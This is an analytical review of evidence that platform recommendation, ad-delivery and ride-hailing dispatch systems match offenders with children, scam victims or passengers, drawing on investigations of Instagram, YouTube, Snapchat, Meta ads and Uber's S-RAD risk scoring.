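In a June 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network*, Horwitz and Blunt reported that Instagram was helping buyers and sellers of child sexual abuse material find each other. They drew on work by the Stanford Internet Observatory and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

*Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (Thiel, DiResta and Stamos, 2023) describes large networks of accounts, apparently run by minors, that advertised sexual images of themselves. The Stanford researchers found 405 sellers on Instagram, 112 of whom had a combined 22,000 unique followers. Thiel said most of the sellers appeared to be between 12 and 17, though some may have been impostors or scammers. A child who sells such images is a victim, so a buyer who finds the child's account is an offender reaching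 a target.

The team found the 405 sellers mainly by searching for accounts and mapping who followed whom, so the figure does not count what Instagram recommended. Thiel explained this in *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, a Stanford Law School podcast about the research. The evidence about recommendations comes from test accounts. After one test account viewed a single account in the network, Instagram immediately suggested purported sellers and buyers. Following a handful of the suggestions filled the test account with content that sexualised children. Thiel said that a user who followed a few sellers could easily get 40 or 50 more on one page of suggestions, and sometimes buyers too.

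Two of the three matching patterns appear here. Instagram shows targets to an offender when it suggests sellers to a potential buyer, and it introduces offenders to each other when it suggests other buyers.

Horwitz and Blunt don't say how many test accounts they used or whether any were controls. That matters less than usual, because nobody would expect an ordinary new account to receive dozens of suggestions to follow sellers of abuse material. A control would still have helped separate the effect of viewing one account from the effect of following several.

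Further evidence came by accident when Sarah Adams, a Canadian mother who campaigns against child exploitation, viewed an offensive account for a few seconds to report it. Over the next few days, parents who had looked at her profile told her that Instagram was recommending the account to them. Her brief visit seems to have changed what Instagram recommended to people who had no interest in the material.

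The team found 128 sellers on Twitter, less than a third of the number on Instagram. Instagram had far more users, so these counts don't show that sellers were more common there. A more telling difference is that Twitter, according to Thiel, suggested a few related accounts and then moved on to large, prominent ones, such as a sports league's. The exposure model would predict this difference, but Twitter also removed sellers faster, which would have left fewer to recommend.

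### Networks that grow back

Meta removed many of the accounts that the Journal and Stanford had reported. Brian Levine, who directs the Massachusetts laboratory, then looked at some of the remaining sellers, and viewing even one led Instagram to recommend new ones. Alex Stamos of Stanford described the effect as "self-healing". A seller whose account Instagram has removed can return and reconnect with the remaining sellers, and Instagram then recommends the seller to everyone else. Removing accounts one at a time therefore does little unless the place manager also changes how its recommendations connect people.

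Two weeks after the Journal's article, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2023) published a letter in which two senators told Meta that such networks were still operating. Stanford Internet Observatory's later *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* found 162 likely sellers and 70 likely buyers on Instagram. The fall from 405 sellers isn't good evidence of improvement, because the researchers spent months on the original investigation but gathered most of the new data in a week.

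Meta acknowledged enforcement failures and set up a task force. It said it had removed 490,000 accounts in January 2023 for breaking its child safety rules and was working to stop its systems from recommending potentially paedophilic adults to one another. It also said that fewer than one in 10,000 posts viewed on Instagram involved child exploitation.

Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, objected to using that last figure. He considers prevalence a good measure for hate speech, where the aim is to keep posts away from people who don't want to see them, but a trade between buyers and sellers causes harm whether or not anyone else sees a post. He also thought the number was high. At one in 10,000, someone who views 200 posts a day would come across child exploitation about every 50 days if it were spread evenly, which it almost certainly isn't.

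### Accounts that followed young athletes

The sellers' accounts were openly criminal, so following them gave Instagram a very clear signal. The Journal's next tests used a weaker signal. Reporters set up accounts as adults and followed only teenage and preteen gymnasts, cheerleaders and other influencers. They chose these influencers because their followers often included large numbers of adult men, many of whom had also shown an interest in sexual content.

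Fox Business' *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*, a republished Journal article from November 2023, reports that Reels, Instagram's short-video service, showed the test accounts suggestive footage of children and overtly sexual videos of adults. After the accounts also followed some of the young people's adult followers, the recommendations became more disturbing. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection separately ran similar tests and got similar results.

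Experts told the Journal that the system had apparently learned what some followers of young girls respond to and then shown the same things to other followers, a method called collaborative filtering.

The article doesn't say how many accounts were used or what share of the videos were harmful, and it reports no control group, such as accounts that followed adult gymnasts. The lack of a control matters more here than in the June investigation, because Reels might show sexual videos of adults to many new users. Later tests by the Journal and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, suggest that it did. According to Quartz, Instagram served sexual videos even to new accounts registered to 13-year-olds, while Snapchat and TikTok did not. Some of what the Journal saw in 2023 may therefore have been what Reels showed new users generally. It is much harder to explain the sexualised footage of children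 that way, or the change after the accounts followed the adult followers.

Meta objected that the tests created a "manufactured experience" unlike what billions of users see. Most users surely do see something different, but the tests imitated adults who follow only young girls, and few users do that. The company declined to explain why its algorithms had assembled these streams. Staff reportedly already knew about the problem, and an analysis before the launch of Reels had recommended that Meta either improve detection or not recommend videos of children at all. Vaishnavi J, Meta's former head of youth policy, said the company did neither at the time. A Meta vice president replied that the company had tested Reels for nearly a year with robust safety controls.

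The Wall Street Journal's *The Influencer Is a Young Teenage Girl* (2024) gives an example from the child's side, a real account that a mother in the American Midwest ran for her daughter, a dancer. At first the mother spent hours a day blocking men and deleting comments. But the men's heavy engagement brought the account more exposure, and blocking them would have ended her daughter's hopes of becoming an influencer, so she began blocking fewer. The account later had more than 100,000 followers, and the audience of its successor was about 92% male. When Meta's staff reviewed the 428 people who paid for extra content, they found that 180 (about 42%) had shown problematic behaviour.

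It is unclear how many of the men came through recommendations, since photographs of the girl also circulated on another service. Her mother was present and knew about the danger, but the ranking system gave her a reason to tolerate it. Examining the system's design alone would not show that a child could lose a guardian in this way.

### Ordinary videos of children on YouTube

Four years earlier, three researchers had found something similar on YouTube while studying politics. In *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) explain how they and Yasodora Córdova mapped Brazilian YouTube. They began with 451 channels and added those that the channels' owners suggested, which gave them 1,851 starting points. They then collected the channels YouTube recommended beside each one, repeated this for the new channels, and continued for five steps, which produced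 a network of 12,341 channels.

One part of the network consisted of sexually suggestive channels. The researchers took the most-viewed videos from these and collected the top 20 recommendations for each. One of the groups of channels that emerged was made up mostly of videos of small children. Most of the few videos they inspected had only three or four views, but one had more than 250,000.

The New York Times reported the findings in an article that the NZ Herald republished. A server had opened videos and followed YouTube's top recommendations thousands of times. The recommendations often led from sexual videos of adults to videos of younger and younger women, and then to videos of partly clothed children. Many of the children's videos were innocent home movies. One mother in Rio de Janeiro found that a video of her 10-year-old daughter playing in a pool had 400,000 views. Some videos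 linked to the children's social media accounts, which gave viewers a way to contact them.

The researchers also used the map to measure distance in clicks. More than half of the channels in the network led to the problematic ones, but most were more than ten clicks away. If half of all viewers stop after each click, only about one in a thousand will make ten clicks. An ordinary viewer of political videos was therefore unlikely to arrive by accident. Viewers who began with sexual videos were much closer, as were the people most likely to be looking for such material.

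A map of recommendations doesn't show how many people follow them. The researchers had used YouTube's channel recommendations partly to check that the pattern wasn't noise in the video recommendations, but YouTube said users rarely clicked on the channel recommendations. The company also denied that its system had a "rabbit hole" effect. The view counts are some evidence against a complete denial, but they don't show how many views came from recommendations rather than from searches or links elsewhere.

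YouTube said in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019) that it had reduced recommendations of videos showing minors in risky situations, applying the change to tens of millions of videos. It would not stop recommending videos of children altogether, because their creators relied on the traffic. It also removed the channel recommendations, saying few people used them. Without them, nobody could repeat the original test to see whether the changes had worked.

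### Friend suggestions on Snapchat

Tests on Snapchat give more direct evidence of whom recommendations bring together. Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation that studies online harm, examined drug sales in *Din digitale pusher i børnehøjde* (2025). It created two new accounts with a stated age of 13 and connected each to one existing test account that had been in contact with drug sellers. Within hours, Snapchat suggested at least 10 suspected sellers to one new account and more than 70 to the other, although neither had shown any interest in drugs.

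The organisation concluded that a 13-year-old with one friend who had bought drugs could meet dealers this way. That is possible, but the test probably overstates how likely it is, because the existing account was set up for the investigation and drug sellers may have made up most of its contacts. A teenager who has bought drugs might have two sellers among 150 friends, and a search of friends of friends would then find mostly classmates. A better test would vary the proportion of sellers among the friend's contacts. The result still shows that a mutual friend is no safeguard when that friend's other contacts are offenders.

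*What Does a 13-Year-Old See on Snapchat in a Normal Week?* (Istook, 2026) describes tests by the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that Istook leads. Testers used two accounts registered to 13-year-olds. On each, they spent six hours viewing what Snapchat recommended and followed 50 creators. Snapchat suggested unknown adults with no mutual connections as friends. Some of these adults were content creators, so popularity may explain the suggestions better than any learned match between adults and children.

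In 2022, Snapchat said it would suggest users under 18 as friends only to people who share enough mutual friends with them. That promise covers showing minors to adults, but the tests found adults being shown to minors, which the rule may not prevent. In the Heat Initiative's survey of 1,000 Americans aged 10 to 17, 51% said Snapchat had suggested people they didn't know in real life. Of that group, 35% thought the suggested person was an adult, which is about 18% of everyone surveyed. Snapchat responded publicly to the tests, and it announced changes to teenagers' accounts soon after the survey came out in June 2026.

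### Extremist groups on Facebook

Facebook's staff had noticed well before these tests that its recommendations brought like-minded people together. Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that, according to an internal presentation from 2016, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools. Joining such a group is not usually a crime, but it can introduce potential offenders to one another, as Instagram's suggestions did for buyers.

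Like the 80% figure for People You May Know, this figure has no baseline, such as the share of joins to gardening groups that came from recommendations. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016.

Evidence from real users can look very different from the results of tests. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023) summarises a study that monitored what 1,181 people watched on YouTube. Only 6% watched extremist videos, and most of these people had deliberately subscribed to extremist channels. The study covered the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so it can't show what happened earlier. The findings are also compatible with tests in which an account that behaves unusually gets unusual recommendations, since a small share of users can account for most of the harm.

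### How far the results can be trusted

A test with few accounts can give a misleading answer, even if it records thousands of recommendations. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, created ten accounts with an age of 13 and ten with an age just over 18, and collected more than 7,000 videos. A language model judged fewer than 10% of the videos in either group's feeds to be harmful. The medians were 2.3% for the younger accounts and 3.4% for the adult ones, but two of the younger accounts had about 14% and 25%. A researcher who had created only one young account could have reported that the service was safe or that it was alarming, depending on the account. ÖIAT, an Austrian institute, studied Snapchat with four profiles that varied by age and interest, so it had only one account for each combination.

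The labels can also be misleading. Xue and colleagues concluded that TikTok treated the two age groups much alike, but the language model that labeled the videos was right only 59% of the time when it called one harmful. Its errors could have hidden a real difference. When people checked 100 of the videos, half of them from searches, they judged 26 of the 50 from adult accounts to be harmful, compared with 15 of the 50 from young accounts.

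Researchers also choose what their accounts do. The University of Southern Denmark describes a TikTok profile posing as a 13-year-old that was shown mostly dancing and animals. After the profile searched for nicotine, TikTok kept showing it nicotine content. This shows how TikTok responds to a child who searches for nicotine, but not how many children do. Test accounts also tend to focus on one interest. A real offender probably follows friends and football clubs too, which would make their recommendations more mixed.

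In Sitra's *Algorithms and democracy* (2026), a Finnish study of political content, what the simulated users did had no reliable effect on what they saw. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and their results soon went out of date. It also noted that academic audits had concentrated on search engines and YouTube and neglected Instagram, where most of the evidence about child exploitation comes from journalists and campaigners.

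The Instagram findings are more reliable than any single test because the Journal, Stanford and the Canadian centre got similar results separately. The Journal told Meta about its Reels tests in August 2023, and the problem was still there in November. In Meta's own 2019 test, Instagram also recommended a minor to an account that behaved like a groomer's. Together, the tests establish that Instagram could match offenders with children and with one another over several years. They can't show how many offenders it matched or how it behaves now.

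### Legal and ethical limits

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States, with no general exception for research, so academics and journalists can't simply follow recommendations wherever they lead. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* describes systems its team built to study the networks without seeing or storing the material. On Twitter, the team automatically checked images against a database of known abuse images, discarded them, and reported what it found to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It could no longer run these checks after Twitter withdrew the team's access to its data.

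Such laws also discourage companies from testing their own products. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, legal risk makes it harder for mainstream AI developers to check whether their models can produce abuse material.

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch took legal advice before continuing their YouTube study, and decided against an ordinary academic paper because peer review could have taken a year and a repeatable method would have shown readers how to find the videos. They described the method publicly only after YouTube had removed the feature it depended on. This was a sensible choice, but outsiders have to take more on trust than in most research.

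Posing as a child also raises ethical questions about contact with real users. Xue and colleagues said they needed no ethics approval because their accounts had no such contact. The Danish investigators, posing as 13-year-olds, asked drug sellers about products and prices to prove that the accounts they reported were genuine. Researchers can record friend suggestions without talking to anyone, and talking to a suspected offender could disrupt a police investigation.

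Even a silent account may affect other people, as Sarah Adams's brief visit did. When a test account follows a child, the recommender may show the child to adults with similar accounts. Researchers can reduce this risk by following as few real children as possible and deleting the test accounts afterwards, but they can't be sure that deletion removes what the system has learned from them.

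## What advertising experiments and records show

In an advertising experiment, researchers place an advertisement and the platform reports what kinds of people saw it. Researchers use test accounts, by contrast, to record what a platform shows to one invented user. Anyone can buy an advertisement, so outsiders can experiment on a live delivery system without the company's cooperation.

### Targeting and delivery

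An advertiser chooses the text and pictures, a budget, a goal such as clicks, and an allowed audience, for instance everyone in the United States interested in dance. Advertisers call this last choice "targeting", although the people they choose are customers, not targets in the criminological sense. The platform then decides who in the allowed audience sees the ad, a step called delivery.

Whenever a user's feed has room for an ad, Meta holds an auction among all the ads that the user is eligible to see, and it normally bids on each advertiser's behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

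total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click on a running-shoe ad with a quality score of 0.01. The model predicts a 3% chance that a particular man will click and a 1% chance that a particular woman will. The ad's total value is then 0.07 for the man and 0.03 for the woman. If the best rival ad is worth 0.05 for both, the man sees the shoe ad and the woman doesn't, even though the advertiser allowed it to be shown to both. With a $5 bid, the values would be 0.16 and 0.06, and both would see it. The auction can therefore turn a modest difference in predictions into one person seeing the ad and the other not, and the bid affects who sees the ad as well as how many people do.

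### Skewed delivery under neutral targeting

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether delivery alone could skew an audience. They ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same budget and allowed audience, and varied one feature. Facebook reports an ad's audience by gender and region but not by race, so they used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. A viewer's region then indicated the viewer's race.

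An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, while the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% female. Among ads for real job listings, those for lumber jobs reached audiences that were more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while those for janitors reached audiences that were more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. The audience for the same ad could also change with its daily budget, from over 55% male when the budget was very low to under 45% male when it was high, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach.

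The picture affected who saw an ad far more than the text or headline did, and the skew was there from the start. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences almost reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before. They then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the ads were open to all American users, the audience was still about 58% men for the "masculine" pictures and about 44% men for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified them itself. A system that works this way can direct a new photograph of a child towards particular users before anybody has responded to it.

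These experiments compared men with women and Black users with white users, not offenders with everyone else. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, came closer to that comparison by changing only the person in the picture. Women made up 58% of the audience for pictures of older women but 43% for pictures of teenage girls. Pictures of younger women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over. Kaplan and colleagues got nearly the same results with stock photographs as with computer-generated faces, which let them hold clothing and expression constant.

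The platform can reduce such skews. In 2022, Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to adjust the delivery of housing ads. Under the settlement, skew is the share of views that would have to move between groups for an ad's audience to match the eligible one. If the eligible audience is half men and half women and the ad goes 40% to men, the skew is 10%. Imana and colleagues ran identical ads with and without the adjustment. For race, the skew was above 10% in all 18 unadjusted ads and below 10% in all 18 adjusted ones. Across all their experiments, the adjustment cut the number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In job and credit ads, where Meta applies the adjustment voluntarily, they found that delivery stayed almost as skewed as without it.

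### The jewellery advertisement

A maker of children's jewellery promoted photographs on Instagram of a five-year-old girl wearing a charm. She aimed the ads at people interested in parenting, children and ballet, topics that Meta identified as appealing mostly to women, but the ads went almost entirely to adult men. She contacted the New York Times, which repeated her campaign and reported the results in *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (Keller and Valentino-DeVries, 2024).

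The Times opened two Instagram accounts and promoted the same photographs without any text. The girl's face was turned away from the camera. Other posts showed the clothing and jewellery without her, or with a black box covering her. All went to people interested in topics such as childhood, dance and cheerleading. Across the tests, men made up about 80% of the audience on average. One group of tests compared the two kinds of picture directly:

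| Audience | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's estimate of the allowed audience | 32% | 68% |
| Shown the clothing and jewellery alone | 64% | 33% |
| Shown the girl wearing them | 95% | 4% |

Competition between advertisers could explain the first jump, from 32% to 64%. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the 2019 experiments, told the Times that advertisers compete to reach women because women dominate American consumer spending, so men are easier to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) had found the same effect with a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology, which fewer women saw because younger women cost more to reach. But competition should have been much the same for both versions of the jewellery ad, so it can't explain why adding the girl cut the share of women from 33% to 4%. Sapiezynski said the algorithm had probably focused on men who had interacted with similar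 content.

Meta dismissed the tests as a "manufactured experience", as it had the Journal's Reels tests, and said it was unsound to draw conclusions from limited data. It acknowledged the competition for female viewers. It also said that the ads were "low quality" because they came from new accounts and had no text, and that its audience tool only estimates who might be eligible to see an ad. The tool's limits are a good reason not to rely on the 32%. The ads' quality is a weaker explanation because, as Sapiezynski replied, both versions had the same faults.

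Ads with pictures of girls don't always go mostly to men. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, 55% of the people they reached were women. Those ads used stock photographs on Facebook and audiences balanced by the researchers, while the Times used one girl's photographs on Instagram and an audience interested in things like cheerleading. Any of these differences could matter, so the 95% figure can't be generalized to all children's advertising. Several small businesses had similar trouble, though. The owner of a dancewear shop said that men had made up as much as 75% of her audience until she excluded them, and that few of them bought anything.

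The test also measured how some viewers responded, which the earlier experiments couldn't do. Dozens of Instagram users contacted the accounts. Some sent sexual messages, and one offered to pay for sexual acts with the girl. Among those who had messaged, liked or commented, the Times identified four convicted sex offenders and five other men with arrest records for crimes against children. About three dozen of the men followed accounts that parents ran for child influencers. Others said they had replied out of concern. Keller and Valentino-DeVries don't report how many people saw the ads or separate the responses by version, so the results give no rate of harmful responses per viewer.

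A reviewer looking for harmful ads would have found nothing wrong with a photograph of a charm necklace. Former Meta employees told the newspaper that safety teams tried to spot ads for scams or drugs, but found it harder to identify harmless ads shown to potentially harmful audiences. The merchant was therefore the most likely guardian. She had the audience figures and a commercial reason to object, because men who like a picture of a child rarely buy children's jewellery.

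### When the advertiser is the offender

In fraud, the offender pays for the ad and the delivery system looks for targets. A fraudster doesn't need to know who is likely to believe in a miracle investment, since the model can learn this from who clicks. Kaplan and colleagues cite press reporting that scammers have relied on Facebook's delivery in this way. Unlike the jeweller, who lost sales when the ads reached the wrong people, a fraudster profits from the match, so has no reason to correct it and can spend some of the money on more ads.

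The best evidence on the scale of scam advertising comes from internal Meta documents that Horwitz (2025) described in a series of Reuters reports from November 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Counting only ads with clear signs of fraud, Meta estimated that it showed them to users 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

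Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people stopped bothering to report them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages.

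According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose that 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent and that the predictions are accurate. A 95% threshold leaves all of them on the platform, including about 900 fraudsters, to protect about 100 honest businesses. A high threshold for a permanent ban is defensible because a wrongful ban can ruin a small firm, but continuing to deliver suspected advertisers' ads is harder to defend.

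Suspected fraudsters below the threshold had to pay more to win auctions. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive, and that testing showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in advertising revenue. The auction formula suggests that the penalty also narrows a fraudulent ad's audience to the users estimated to be most likely to respond. If a fraudster bids $10 per response and the best rival ad is worth $0.10, then, ignoring the quality score, the fraudster wins every user whose estimated action rate is above 1%. A penalty that halves the value of the bid raises that cutoff to 2%. The penalty should still reduce harm, but by less than it reduces views.

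Horwitz also placed test ads in November 2025, promising an improbable weekly return of 10%. They reached more than 20,000 users and drew over three dozen inquiries, to which he replied that he was a reporter. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variations, which it would have tested against one another so that his money went to the most effective, but he declined. This service is useful to an honest business, but it would also help a fraudster find the most persuasive version of a false ad.

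### Who sees deceptive advertisements

Meta's system will probably show more scam ads to anyone who clicks on one, according to the Reuters documents, because it chooses ads to suit each person's interests. An engagement optimizer should do this if it counts mistaken clicks as signs of interest. But Horwitz gives no figure for the increase, and people who click on a scam ad may be those who would have seen more of them anyway. Meta could test whether the clicks cause the increase by ignoring a random half of all clicks on ads that it later removes as fraudulent, then comparing how many scam ads each group of users sees afterwards.

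Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, recruited a panel of Americans who installed a browser extension that collected every ad in their Facebook feeds for three months. Trained readers manually sorted 32,587 ads from 132 participants' feeds, checking advertisers' websites and reviews when an ad looked suspicious. They classed 1.8% of the ads as deceptive, a category that includes fraudulent offers and misleading claims.

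About a quarter of the panel, 36 participants, received 80% of all views of deceptive ads. For ordinary ads, 60 participants accounted for the same share. Age explained part of the difference. Deceptive ads made up about 0.8% of the ads seen by younger white men without a degree, and about 1.9%, or roughly 2.4 times as much, for otherwise similar men born before 1980.

Advertisers were partly responsible, since they included older people in the allowed audience for deceptive ads more often than for ordinary ones. To isolate Facebook's part, the panel study separately analyzed ads that advertisers allowed every adult in the country to see. Among these, older participants saw 4.1 percentage points more clickbait. They also saw about 1.1 points more deceptive advertising, but this difference was not statistically significant. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive advertising, which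 was significant but based on only 16 people.

The panel provides good evidence that a minority of users receive most of the deceptive ads, and weaker evidence about why. It recorded only desktop browsing and included no data on how much each advertiser had spent. It measured exposure, not losses, so it can't show whether the people who saw the most scams were the ones who lost money.

### Enforcement and blocked advertisements

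Meta's records suggest that enforcement reduces banned advertising while it continues. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary.

Checking advertisers' identities also helped, but it moved some of the harm to other countries. After Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory, Meta found in tests that scam ads there fell by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over a year, including 96% for investment scams, but it was counting particular kinds of scam and had also introduced several other measures. Meta's staff found that its algorithms showed the ads blocked in Taiwan to users in other countries, and noted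 that the harm would move too. Ordinary displacement requires an offender to decide to try somewhere else, but these advertisers had already authorised several countries, so the delivery system could redirect their ads without a new decision from them.

Meta staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%. The company decided to do so only where the law required it. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures, and he disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

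The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters reports and alleging that the company knowingly exposed users to fraud. Meta strongly disagrees. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026) reports that the Commission found that millions of deceptive ads had drawn billions of views in the EU, and that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the harm was. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press account relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The company can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

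*Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Meta could be fined up to 6% of its turnover, which would be almost $10 billion on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The size of the fine matters because a company has little reason to change its delivery system if it can pay the fine out of the proceeds. According to the Reuters documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months.

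### Why advertising gives cleaner causal evidence

When a platform suggests a child's account to an offender, the offender might have found the same child by searching. That doubt is smaller with ads, because hardly anyone searches for them. A man sees a jewellery ad in his feed because the advertiser allowed it and the platform delivered it, and since the advertiser's part is known, the platform's part is easier to identify. Whether an ad caused the harm that followed is less certain, because someone who loses money to one investment scam might otherwise have fallen for another.

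Researchers can also control an ad much more fully than an account. They can run two versions at the same time, with the same budget and audience, and change only the picture. The platform then reports the age, gender and region of the people each version reached. A friend suggestion, by contrast, depends on the histories of both users, so two test accounts soon stop being comparable. Instagram also doesn't show a child which adults were shown the child's account as a suggestion.

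Even so, advertisers learn only about broad groups. Meta's reports don't identify likely offenders, so the Times had to search court records for the men who responded. Applying the results to friend suggestions also assumes that the ad and friend-suggestion systems learn in similar ways. Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist, told the newspaper that there are "huge similarities" between the models behind Meta's ads and those behind its content recommendations. He wasn't describing friend suggestions, though that system also ranks candidates by predicted response.

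## What ride-hailing and dating records show about risky pairs

A ride-hailing company picks the driver for each passenger, and the two usually travel alone together. The company also records who rode with whom, where the car went and who complained afterwards. It can therefore check whether a reported offence followed a pairing it made, which isn't possible with victim surveys. Uber has used such records to score the risk of sexual assault for each possible pair of driver and passenger.

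### How Uber scores a pair

*Uber’s Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation based partly on sealed court records, reports that Uber's data scientists had concluded by 2016 that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 model used 43 predictors, including feedback that called a driver "creepy", past safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup point. It led to Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), a tool that Uber tested in Los Angeles in 2018 and had extended across the United States by 2022.

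When a passenger requests a ride, Uber finds the drivers who could take it. S-RAD scores each possible pairing from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. The dispatch system uses these scores along with distance and the number of drivers and passengers nearby. If a score passes a threshold, Uber can block the match. The thresholds vary by city and time of day, according to Courthouse News' report from a trial in Phoenix, *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*. Uber can instead move a risky match down the list, according to the definitions in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026).

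Uber hasn't published how it weighs the risk score against waiting time. In an invented example, driver A is 3 minutes away with a score of 0.81, driver B is 9 minutes away with a score of 0.40, and Uber sends the driver with the lower total of waiting time and weighted risk. If Uber counts a full point of risk as 10 minutes of waiting, A's total is 3 + 8.1 = 11.1 and B's is 9 + 4 = 13, so it sends A. If it counts a full point as 20 minutes, A's total is 19.2 and B's is 17, so it sends B.

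Changing the pairs can reduce harm even if Uber bans nobody. Suppose one of two drivers is five times as risky as the other, one of two passengers is four times as vulnerable as the other, and a pair's risk is the product of the two numbers. If the riskier driver picks up the more vulnerable passenger, the total risk is 5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 21. If the drivers swap passengers, it is 5 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 9. The swap lowers the total because this example multiplies the numbers. If it added them, both arrangements would total 11. The swap also raises the less vulnerable passenger's risk from 1 to 5 without that passenger knowing.

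Uber has given conflicting accounts of what goes into the score. Its *Our commitment to safety* says matching may consider ratings and previous feedback from other users, but not race, gender or age. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score uses neither past complaints against the driver nor the driver's gender. The system may have changed, or "feedback" may exclude formal complaints.

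Night work can also count against a driver or in their favour. According to Courthouse News, S-RAD scores drivers as riskier if they have a high rate of weekend and night-time requests, because such drivers may be looking for easy victims. But Hannah Nilles (2025) writes in *Uber's record on safety is clear* that when a new user requests a late-night ride from a nightlife area, for example, the system may favour drivers with a strong record of late-night trips. Both could be true if the model distinguishes drivers who have worked many nights without trouble from those who work almost only at night.

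### What the 10% reduction means

Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, credits S-RAD with cutting the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports by 10% since its launch, as part of a 44% fall between 2017 and 2022. Uber's safety page gives the same 10% but counts it from the full launch in 2022. A reduction that began in 2022 could have contributed very little to the 44% fall, which ended that year, although earlier, partial versions of S-RAD may have contributed more.

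Even on Nilles's account, S-RAD explains only a small part of the fall. On a scale where the 2017 rate is 100, the 2022 rate was 56. If S-RAD cut the 2022 rate by 10%, the rate would have been about 62 without it (56 / 0.9). S-RAD would then account for about 6 points of the 44-point fall, or a seventh.

Uber introduced many other safety measures in those years, including an emergency button and alerts about unexpected stops. The pandemic also changed how people travelled. According to Fortune (2026), Uber counted 5,981 reports of serious sexual assault in 2017 and 2018 and 2,717 in 2021 and 2022. The 44% figure accounts for the number of trips, but not for changes in the kind of trip, such as fewer late rides home from bars.

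A before-and-after comparison therefore can't isolate S-RAD's effect, but Uber may have been able to make a better one. The Northern California court's order refers to an S-RAD "holdout group", a subset of trips that Uber scored without acting on the scores. If Uber chose those trips at random, comparing them with the rest would be a proper experiment. Uber describes its method only as "common scientific methods of analysis" and calls the 10% an estimate for the five most serious categories of assault.

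Those categories are so rare that even a good experiment would need an enormous number of trips. Uber disclosed 12,522 such reports from 6.3 billion American trips between 2017 and 2022, or about two per million. Uber would need roughly 1.5 billion trips, with half of them held out, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual level of statistical significance. With only 5% held out, it would need about 7.5 billion, or about seven years of trips at that period's average volume. A 10% reduction measured with a small holdout group would therefore have a wide margin of error.

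Including less serious reports would make the test much easier. Uber received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct over the same six years, enough that an even split would need fewer than 50 million trips. But Nilles says that about three-quarters of these reports concerned things like flirting or comments on appearance, and that Uber hadn't audited them. A fall in such behavior wouldn't establish that S-RAD prevents rape.

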